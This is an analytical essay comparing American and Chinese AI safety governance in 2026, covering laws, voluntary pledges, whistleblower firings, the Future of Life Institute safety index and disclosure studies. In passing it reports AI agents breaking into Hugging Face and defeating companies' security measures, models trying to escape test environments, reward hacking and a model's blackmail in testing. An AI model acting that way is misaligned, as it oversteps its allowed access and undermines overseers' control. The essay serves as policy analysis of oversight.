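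All of these arrangements are voluntary. In late September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an unenforceable agreement in which they pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

### Employees who object in public

American labs also employ people who criticise them openly. In July 2026, staff at several companies signed a letter asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the total at 1,386 signatories and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of frontier lab staff. Mowshowitz quotes both figures in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Even if her guess is too high by half, the letter shows considerable dissent among people still employed at the labs.

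Within about three months, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, in a dispute. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts it. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been among the more outspoken people at OpenAI who worried about Astra, which the company described as its best-aligned model yet.

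OpenAI says all three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers call this a pretext. They say the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell who is right. The firings can have a chilling effect either way, because colleagues who believe the researchers' account will be more careful about whom they talk to.

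The episode supports both sides. The dismissals became national news within days, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said he would demand an explanation (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). But Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

California law offers such employees only partial help. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) showed that late amendments had narrowed the group it protects. The final text covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects what they tell the authorities or responsible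 people within the company, but not contact with an outside research group, which is what OpenAI's accusation concerned. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, the main binding law in this area, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and report on their safety assessments before deploying a new frontier model (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

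California's law also requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. China's registration rules exempt internal use, so California's law is broader on this point.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the logic as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

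The law is weak because a company can change its promise and can afford the fine, which for the smallest company in the higher tier would be 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law also sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, included third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, left audits out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

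Newsom has since moved partway back towards the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he signed two laws on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, though neither requires developers to be audited. He then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) on 18 September, citing AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reported that the order told state agencies to implement the audit laws faster and to consider on-site auditors and emergency shutdown mechanisms. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the vetoed bill.

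The agencies responded in November by recommending state safety standards, mandatory outside verification throughout development, power to order a shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are only recommendations so far, but if California enacted all of them, the state would have much of the authority that defenders of the Chinese system say America lacks.

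| Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Requires published frameworks and risk reports; protects some whistleblowers | In force |
| California SB 813 | Sets up state-approved verifiers for optional audits | Signed; criteria for verifiers due May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and rules on their independence | Signed; register starts in 2029 |
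| California's November proposals | Would add compulsory standards, verification and shutdown powers | Recommendations only |
| New York RAISE Act | Imposes transparency and safety duties on frontier developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting | Enacted |
| Federal pre-release review | Gives the government 30 days with a model before release | Voluntary |
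| White House Accord | Commits signatories to outside auditors or evaluators | Voluntary |

New York enacted its law in December 2025 but delayed its start for a year, according to BLG's *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among the states on published safety frameworks. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which remain enforceable until a court rules otherwise, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*.

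The US government has nevertheless intervened over individual models. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the voluntary 30-day review came after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for public release. In June, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 within days of its launch, although it was a version of that technology with added safeguards. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

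The US government has restrained a leading company's frontier model on national security grounds, which the Chinese government has not yet publicly done. But it used an export-control directive against Fable 5 rather than a safety law with known criteria. A developer could hardly have planned for that, and the next developer cannot be sure of the same treatment.

### Are the failings known because the system works?

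Defenders answer most of these objections by saying that critics know about the failings because American companies work in the open. Anyone can see that Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, because Anthropic publishes the policy. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, could examine the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI let them see internal records. The Future of Life Institute learned some of what it criticises from a questionnaire that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta chose to answer. xAI did not submit answers, but the Chinese developer Z.ai did, so this kind of openness is not uniquely American.

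The reply is persuasive for documents and policies, but much less so for what happens inside a test or a training run. OpenAI took a week to discover its own agents' break-in, and a free press can't expose something nobody has noticed. Even when the company knows about a problem, it largely controls what evaluators may publish. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings from a pilot assessment of its safety systems this autumn.

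Exposure also has to change something to count as governance. It did after the summer's incidents, when OpenAI strengthened its monitoring, two companies gave evaluators access, and California began drafting tougher rules. It has had less effect on the pause pledges. Anthropic changed its policy in February, and in July the Future of Life Institute was still asking the company to reverse the change.

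## The case against ranking by country

Some observers think ranking the two countries is a mistake. Some argue that companies in the same country differ so much that nationality reveals little about any one of them. Others argue that outsiders know too little about Chinese developers to place them above or below American ones. Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, made the second argument when Reuters looked for Chinese counterparts to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. He said outsiders do not know whether there have been any, and that incidents "might not be publicly reported", according to The Straits Times.

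The two arguments are slightly in tension. Anyone who claims that companies differ needs some way to score them, but agnostics doubt that public evidence can support such scores. Both camps can draw on the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, which is a detailed attempt at scoring companies.

### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies: five American, three Chinese and one French, Mistral. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey. They grouped the indicators into six domains:

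- risk assessment, meaning the tests a company runs on its models
- current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents and military use
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to points on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

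| Company | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance grade | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | No |
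| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No |

### What the country averages hide

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is 2.01 points, almost twice as large. Z.ai and Alibaba both outrank xAI. Most of the American lead comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; the other two American companies average just under 1.0. Judging a country without its best companies would be unfair, but Anthropic's policies do not benefit xAI's customers.

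Companies' rankings also change quickly. In the December 2025 edition, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. Seven months later Meta was fourth and xAI seventh, although both answer to the same government. The Independent reported the December results largely by country, with American companies at the top and Chinese ones at the bottom. DeepSeek and Alibaba did rank at the bottom, but Z.ai ranked above Meta. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) instead separated the three leaders from a mixed group of American and Chinese companies.

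Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, scored worst, although the institute regards the European Union as a leader in AI safety regulation. This is further evidence against judging companies by their country's laws. Three companies failed overall, one each from the United States, China and Europe, and the institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem.

Nationality still matters, though. The American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairings of an American and a Chinese company from the index. The top four companies are all American. All five American companies have published a safety framework, and none of the three Chinese companies has. Someone who knew only where two companies were based would therefore usually guess correctly which scored higher, although a real buyer knows much more than that.

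Three companies are also a small sample for a Chinese average. The institute chose developers mainly from a leaderboard of model performance in April, then made sure each major region had at least one. It did not grade Moonshot, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, MiniMax or StepFun.

### How missing information became a low grade

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The reviewers worked from sheets of this evidence for each company, and the entries for the Chinese companies often contain no information. For DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute wrote "Not Mentioned" under tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and deception.

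Z.ai's entries are only slightly fuller. The company had released the same version of its GLM-5 model that it last tested, but gave no details of the tests. It had published a score of 43.2% on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities. The institute recorded the score but did not count it as risk assessment, a domain in which all three Chinese companies received an F.

An F could mean that a company ran no tests, or that it ran them and told nobody. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, which favours those that publish a lot.

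The survey could have filled some of the gaps, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer it. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before release. The institute found no public mention of such tests for DeepSeek or Alibaba. All three companies received the same grade, although only Z.ai had confirmed that it commissioned no tests.

The effect is clearest in the governance grades, which cover less than their name suggests. One of the four indicators concerns a company's legal structure and the other three concern whistleblowing. For one of the whistleblowing indicators, the institute scored companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points and gave zero wherever it had no information. Google has no public whistleblowing policy but described its arrangements in the survey, and it averaged 5.6. OpenAI, which publishes its policy, averaged 5.4. Z.ai skipped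 the whistleblowing questions and got 0.0, as did DeepSeek. xAI got 1.0 because of answers it had given to the previous survey.

Some of the Chinese companies' low governance scores probably reflect weak whistleblower protection. China has no legal framework protecting AI safety whistleblowers. In 2021 Alibaba dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The institute found no record of retaliation at Z.ai or DeepSeek, and its reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that. Some saw nothing to evaluate, while others noted the absence of reported cases. Alibaba still scored slightly higher than Z.ai on governance, despite the documented case against it.

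The sheets also appear to contain a mistake. Under Alibaba's incident record, they list emergency drills, a round-the-clock duty roster and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and cite the company survey, which Alibaba did not return. These may be Z.ai's answers, because elsewhere the institute praises Z.ai's preparations for incidents. If so, reviewers may have given Alibaba credit that belonged to Z.ai.

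Even small errors matter when scores are this close. If one of five reviewers raised a company's grade in a single domain from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01, which is the difference between Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed.

### Do the indicators favour Western companies?

One way to test for bias is to compare the countries domain by domain. Converting the published letters back into points gives these approximate averages:

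| Domain | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |

The gap between Chinese and US developers almost disappears in the current harms domain, which depends most on how models behave and least on what companies publish about themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba each earned a C- there, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. Chinese models also came top in two of the domain's four sets of benchmarks. The American lead comes almost entirely from the other five domains, where reviewers had to rely much more on company documents.

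The current-harms grades are also biased, however. Chinese law requires labels on AI-generated content, so the institute credited all three Chinese companies with watermarking, while it found none at Anthropic. Reviewers marked American companies down for harms that courts and journalists had exposed, including those alleged in lawsuits over suicides and those behind a $375 million child-safety verdict against Meta. If Chinese courts and media expose fewer such cases, the Chinese grades are too generous.

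The information-sharing domain, by contrast, puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Five of its ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation: reporting to the G7, signing the EU's code of practice, making the Seoul commitments, endorsing a statement on superintelligence, and answering the institute's survey. China does not belong to the G7, and a confidential filing with the CAC earns no credit under any of the five. A company that answers the survey benefits twice, because the institute also uses its answers as evidence in other domains.

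In its defence, the institute says it applied the same search methods and standards of evidence to every company, and that reviewers graded against fixed standards rather than on a curve. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University and heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute explained the relevant Chinese rules for each domain to reviewers, from binding laws to drafts, and told them that Chinese companies may make few voluntary promises partly because their government expects other things of them. It left open whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow government standards not yet in force.

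These steps probably helped the Chinese companies. The institute says that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. It rejects the view that the problem is regional, yet it gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai the same three recommendations, word for word. One of them refers to an absence of reported whistleblowing incidents, which contradicts the institute's own evidence on Alibaba.

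The charge of Western bias is partly justified for the G7 indicator but largely unjustified for risk assessment. A Chinese company can publish the results of a cyberattack test as easily as an American company can, and reviewers in any country could use them.

A better criticism is that the index has two conflicting purposes. The Future of Life Institute wants to make safety practices visible and comparable, and so press companies to improve them. Giving zero for silence suits that aim because it gives companies a reason to publish, but it is a worst-case estimate of what happens inside a company. DeepSeek's 0.47 shows that the company has published very little. That is consistent with the Chinese tester's conclusion, based on a DeepSeek model's behaviour, that the company does more safety work than it announces.

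### Grades from before the break-ins

Reviewers placed OpenAI first in risk assessment, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. They therefore could not consider the July break-in at Hugging Face or later events, such as OpenAI's pauses in training, the evaluators working inside Anthropic and the dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers. It is unclear whether these events would have raised or lowered the scores, because reviewers reward companies for disclosing and responding to incidents as well as for avoiding them.

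The institute had nevertheless noticed a related weakness. OpenAI said in the survey that outside testers finished testing a model only after the company had been using it widely in-house for some time. The institute rightly advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use began.

### The need to decide anyway

The main objection to agnosticism is that many people cannot wait for better evidence. Hospitals must choose suppliers, regulators must decide which models to allow, and diplomats must judge whether the other side can keep an agreement. If they refuse to estimate how well Chinese developers are governed, they will still act on some assumption, probably one they have not examined.

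A buyer has the easiest task because it chooses a product, not a country. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use, so the index is only a starting point. But a buyer has good reason to treat a supplier's silence as a weakness, because undisclosed precautions are of little use to a customer who cannot check or enforce them. A hospital could require test results from every bidder, which would rule out secretive American and Chinese companies alike.

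Regulators can often demand information that companies don't publish. A regulator with the legal power to see a company's test results has little reason to rely on a grade that outsiders based on public documents. If it lacks that power over a foreign developer, it can make disclosure a condition of access to its market.

An average is the wrong figure even for negotiators, who have to deal with whole countries. An agreement to limit dangerous development can fail if a single capable company ignores it, so the weakest developer on each side matters more than the typical one. The lowest American score is xAI's 0.65 and the lowest Chinese score is DeepSeek's 0.47, a far smaller gap than the one between the averages. Treating a lack of disclosure as proof of bad governance is also riskier here than in purchasing, because it could lead diplomats to reject a deal that China was able to keep. Assuming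 that strong state control makes up for the lack of disclosure could lead them to sign a deal that nobody can check. They would do better to make any agreement depend on inspections than on either assumption.

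## What Chinese developers disclose about their own oversight

Outsiders have to judge how Chinese companies supervise their models largely from what the companies publish, and they publish little. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, measured safety disclosure across 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), according to The Indian Express. For nine (1.1%), the result was available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

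These figures could mean that Chinese companies do little safety work, or that they do it without publishing the results. SemiAnalysis did not try to determine which. Baptista notes in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the study measures public disclosure, not whether the companies tested their models internally.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models, and recorded when each became public, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. A release counted only if they found a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to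 ignore its safeguards). A general statement that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not count.

That definition is generous because a single toxicity score is enough, so some of the 31 results may not cover hacking or biological weapons. But SemiAnalysis also counted strictly, without extending a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in ten sizes and published a thorough evaluation of only the largest, SemiAnalysis would record a disclosure rate of 10%, although the evaluation covered the version most likely to be dangerous. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and most of those cannot have been flagships.

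The rule makes sense because a smaller or specially trained version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the flagship, and only testing can show whether it does. But 3.6% probably understates how often the companies publish results for their most capable models. The period also starts before ChatGPT existed, when few developers anywhere published safety tests at launch. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking the nine companies by these percentages, because each names and divides its versions differently.

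The delay in publishing is harder to excuse. For 22 of the 31 releases with a safety result, developers published the result only after launch. They may have run the test earlier, but anyone deciding before then whether to use the model could not consider the result. The delay matters more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

The reported figures also don't account for 13 releases, since 31 and 813 add up to only 844. Presumably the developers of those 13 published something about safety that was too general to qualify.

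SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers, which is the count's biggest limitation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major launches, but companies are most likely to publish reports for launches of that kind. A fair comparison would include every small or experimental American model since 2021, and each size of the open models that Google and OpenAI have released. The American rate would almost certainly be well below 100%. Nobody has shown whether it would be closer to 5% or to 50%, so the Chinese figure alone is not enough to conclude that Chinese companies disclose less.

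Some evidence suggests that developers everywhere report selectively. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*, a summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, says that most frontier developers consistently publish capability benchmarks but no comparable results for safety, fairness, security or factuality. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks the index tracks. This measure is somewhat unfair to companies that design their own safety tests and publish those results instead, as the leading American ones do.

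SemiAnalysis also found, more narrowly and more usefully, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Including many small versions in the sample could not have produced this result, because a single flagship with all three kinds of test would have overturned it. Some developers may still have published one or two kinds.

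### How the leading developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records tests for dangerous capabilities company by company, and gives an idea of what fuller disclosure involves. One developer's entry describes eight hacking challenges that measure skill in reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and operational security. It also covers how the developer set up the test environment and which baselines it used, with page references to the system card and technical report. With that much detail, an outside expert can judge whether the test was hard enough to be informative.

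The table below compares three Chinese developers with OpenAI. The Chinese companies' entries on cyber, biological and outside tests rest mainly on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, so the companies may have published more since. Their entries on loss of control draw on a later article, *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, in which Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviews Chinese technical papers.

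| Developer | Cyber tests | Biological tests | Loss of control | Outside tests before release | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None mentioned | None mentioned | Describes agents' misbehaviour in training | None mentioned | None |
| Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned | Compared Qwen3.8 with rivals on attempts to leave a test environment | None mentioned | None |
| Z.ai | One score for GLM-5; none for GLM-5.2 | No details | Describes agents looking for answers outside the test environment | None commissioned | None |
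| OpenAI | Detailed results for GPT-6 Astra | Outsiders tested GPT-5 | Outsiders tested GPT-5 | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI is a demanding standard, and xAI would look much worse than OpenAI too. Even so, the contrast is clearest in the columns that depend least on how much a company writes about itself, such as whether it commissioned an outside test. Z.ai has said that it did not.

The loss-of-control column is the most favourable to the Chinese companies. In late September, Alibaba published a comparison of its own model with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and reported that its own had also tried to escape. Earlier in the year, its Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way instead of doing the task. The team concluded that this is unavoidable when a model is trained for long enough towards an imperfect goal. The paper shows that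 Alibaba has people who understand the problem, but not that they have the authority to stop a training run.

Openness varies among the other Chinese developers too. Colville considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming about its agents and MiniMax the most opaque. MiniMax has written candidly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in chatbots, but it has not said whether its agents also tried to leave their test environments. Moonshot described difficulty controlling Kimi K3 during training, but it didn't say whether its agents had tried to leave either. By 23 October there was already a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026). When developers release models this quickly, even a good report on one soon stops describing the product customers use.

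The lack of safety frameworks is harder to explain by national custom. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 frameworks in August 2025, including those of Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, states that none of the leading Chinese companies has published one. A framework is also the easiest of these documents to produce, because it requires no test results and reveals no trade secrets. A Chinese company that already had internal thresholds for dangerous capabilities could easily publish them.

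### Where Chinese companies disclose more

Chinese developers are often more open about the models themselves. According to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes. Of the 95 notable models released worldwide in 2025, 80 came without their training code. The AI Index warns that this secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to check developers' safety claims. Readers of an American system card therefore often have to trust the company's account of a model that no outsider can examine in full.

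DeepSeek has also been fairly frank about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* assesses the company for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about building and distributing their models. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pre-training. The assessors noted that the company had not made clear which data it gathered from the web itself and which came from existing public datasets. These disclosures are useful to copyright lawyers and researchers who study bias, but they show little about who monitors the company's AI agents.

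DeepSeek has reported in its technical papers that jailbreaks succeeded against one of its models up to three times as often as against equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica. The company says a "risk control system" solves the problem. Its decision to publish the comparison is still evidence against the idea that Chinese developers publish only flattering numbers.

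### Testing that companies do not publish

DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025, shows how easily people can infer from a lack of published safety tests that none were run. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the model's system card did not mention any safety evaluations, and concluded that DeepSeek did not appear to have done any before release. He allowed that the company might have run tests and kept the results private, and he thought the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. The LessWrong essay is less careful. It says DeepSeek did no "documented" safety testing of V3.2, but also makes the much stronger claim that Chinese companies are not testing for dangerous capabilities before release.

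Chinese companies have almost certainly tested some of the 813 models for which SemiAnalysis found no disclosure, because registration requires a security assessment before a public launch. Companies report the results to the regulator but not to the public, so SemiAnalysis's method cannot distinguish a model that passed such an assessment from one that nobody examined.

What the companies test for matters more than how much they test. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, said in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while officials wrote the first rules and worked through the first approvals. He said compliance has since come to take up many hours of employees' time, "the overwhelming majority" of it on political and social content. His account is informed but isn't a measurement. It is consistent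 with the registration standard, whose pass marks do not cover hacking or loss of control.

The state-backed academy CAICT has said that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic law and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the academy ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. The government's newer safety framework gives the risk more weight, but companies built their testing routines under the older priorities.

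CAICT has begun to evaluate how companies develop models as well as the models' outputs. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* lists a trustworthiness test for companies' model research and development platforms. This test comes closer to examining internal oversight than a set of chatbot questions does. But CAICT does not publish results by company name, so a developer that did well would have to announce it itself.

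A commentary by Leikeji, a Chinese technology outlet, makes the best-known defence of silence, that a lack of disclosure does not necessarily mean poor safety. It argues that American companies time their safety reports to product launches, citing Anthropic's report on blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. It may well be right about the companies' motives, but accurate results published for selfish reasons still leave readers better off than no results. Customers also need safety reports at launch, and only nine of the 857 Chinese releases had a result by then.

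Total silence about dangerous capabilities is also somewhat suspicious, because a company with a reassuring test result on biological weapons would have a reason to publish it. Chinese companies want foreign customers, many of whom distrust them, and such a result would help. This argument is weaker for cyber tests, because a high score might alarm foreign governments or Chinese regulators, and a low one would disappoint customers who want a capable model. It also assumes that managers see safety results as useful advertising, when many seem to see them mainly as a risk to the company's reputation.

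Some companies may not think such tests are necessary yet. The Korea Times reported that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks American providers were debating, and said Chinese developers might need to speed up before they "also feel the risks". Huawei is not one of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count, and at least one of the nine, DeepSeek, takes a different view. In a recent paper co-written by its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

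Developers do some safety work without announcing it. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that in Fangcun AI's tests, DeepSeek 4.1 approached or matched the safety of leading closed models in several areas, which is unlikely to be an accident. But better behaviour in a finished model mostly reflects training, so it is poor evidence that DeepSeek checked whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A Stanford brief quoted in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* says there is "some evidence" that Chinese developers may pay less attention than American ones to the risks usually grouped under AI safety.

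Chinese developers most likely do a lot of unpublished testing of what their chatbots say, and much less testing for catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The claim about chatbot output is well supported, because the law requires those tests. The evidence that they do less of the other testing is a consistent lack of published results and the accounts of people who follow the industry, and one detailed internal report from a major company could overturn it.

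### Pledges and public statements

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated the commitments, which are voluntary, according to *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. The pledge shows that the companies accept that they should answer publicly for safety. But readers can check whether a company has kept its commitments only if it publishes results, and SemiAnalysis found few published results up to September 2026.

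Z.ai's promise at the 2024 Seoul summit is easier to check because the company promised to publish a document. In December 2025 the company indicated that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. By June 2026, two years after the summit, it had not published a safety framework. That is a poor record, and differences between Chinese and Western ideas of transparency do not explain it, since Z.ai chose to make the promise.

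DeepSeek has published a general document about how its models work and how it trains them. The company says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and is developing internal systems for managing risk. It uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, and a mixture of automatic filters and human reviewers to deal with some problems in its data. It also admits that its models can produce false information and that it cannot guarantee that it will prevent this. These statements would be useful to a customer whose contract let it ask for the evidence behind them. On their own, they are too general to count under SemiAnalysis's definition.

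Senior figures have also started to talk about safety in public. Liang and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have both emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment when discussing artificial general intelligence, according to an article by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. Tang has also said that Z.ai's goal is superintelligence and AI that can improve itself, Colville notes. These goals are compatible, and American chief executives say much the same. But a company with that ambition needs stronger internal controls than one that sells chatbots, and neither man described his company's controls in these remarks.

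Stock-market listings could in time provide better information, because investors can hold a company to what it tells them. Z.ai was worth $7 billion at its Hong Kong listing and has since announced plans to list in Shanghai too, according to CAISI. MiniMax has also gone public in Hong Kong. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic has warned investors about existential dangers in the prospectus for its share offering. But such documents are of limited use for judging oversight, because lawyers write the risk section to protect the company if something goes wrong. It tends to list hazards at length and includes little about the controls against them.

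### Safety teams and visible decisions

In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, with the same rank as Seed, its AI research division, and Douyin, its Chinese video app. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists its tasks as finding, generating and cleaning data, setting standards and evaluating quality. The department grew out of a data team founded in 2023, and its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Clean training data can make a model safer, but the listed tasks don't include supervising agents or testing whether a model can hack. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance in mid-October. To judge such a department by more than its name, outsiders would need to know how many people work there, whom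 they report to and whether they can delay a release.

Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a tour of AI companies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, during which journalists met a researcher who trained agents and said his team took some of its cues on safety from Western institutions such as METR. One conversation during an arranged visit proves little about the industry, but it makes it less likely that Chinese engineers are unaware of the tests American companies run, so the missing results probably reflect choices about priorities and publication.

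Decisions about releases are better evidence than pledges, because the company gives something up to make them. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for cyber offence. Both steps suggest that someone at each company considered the model's hacking ability before giving the public full access. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before the weights are public. OpenAI's decision on Astra is much easier to assess, because the company published the threshold that led to it.

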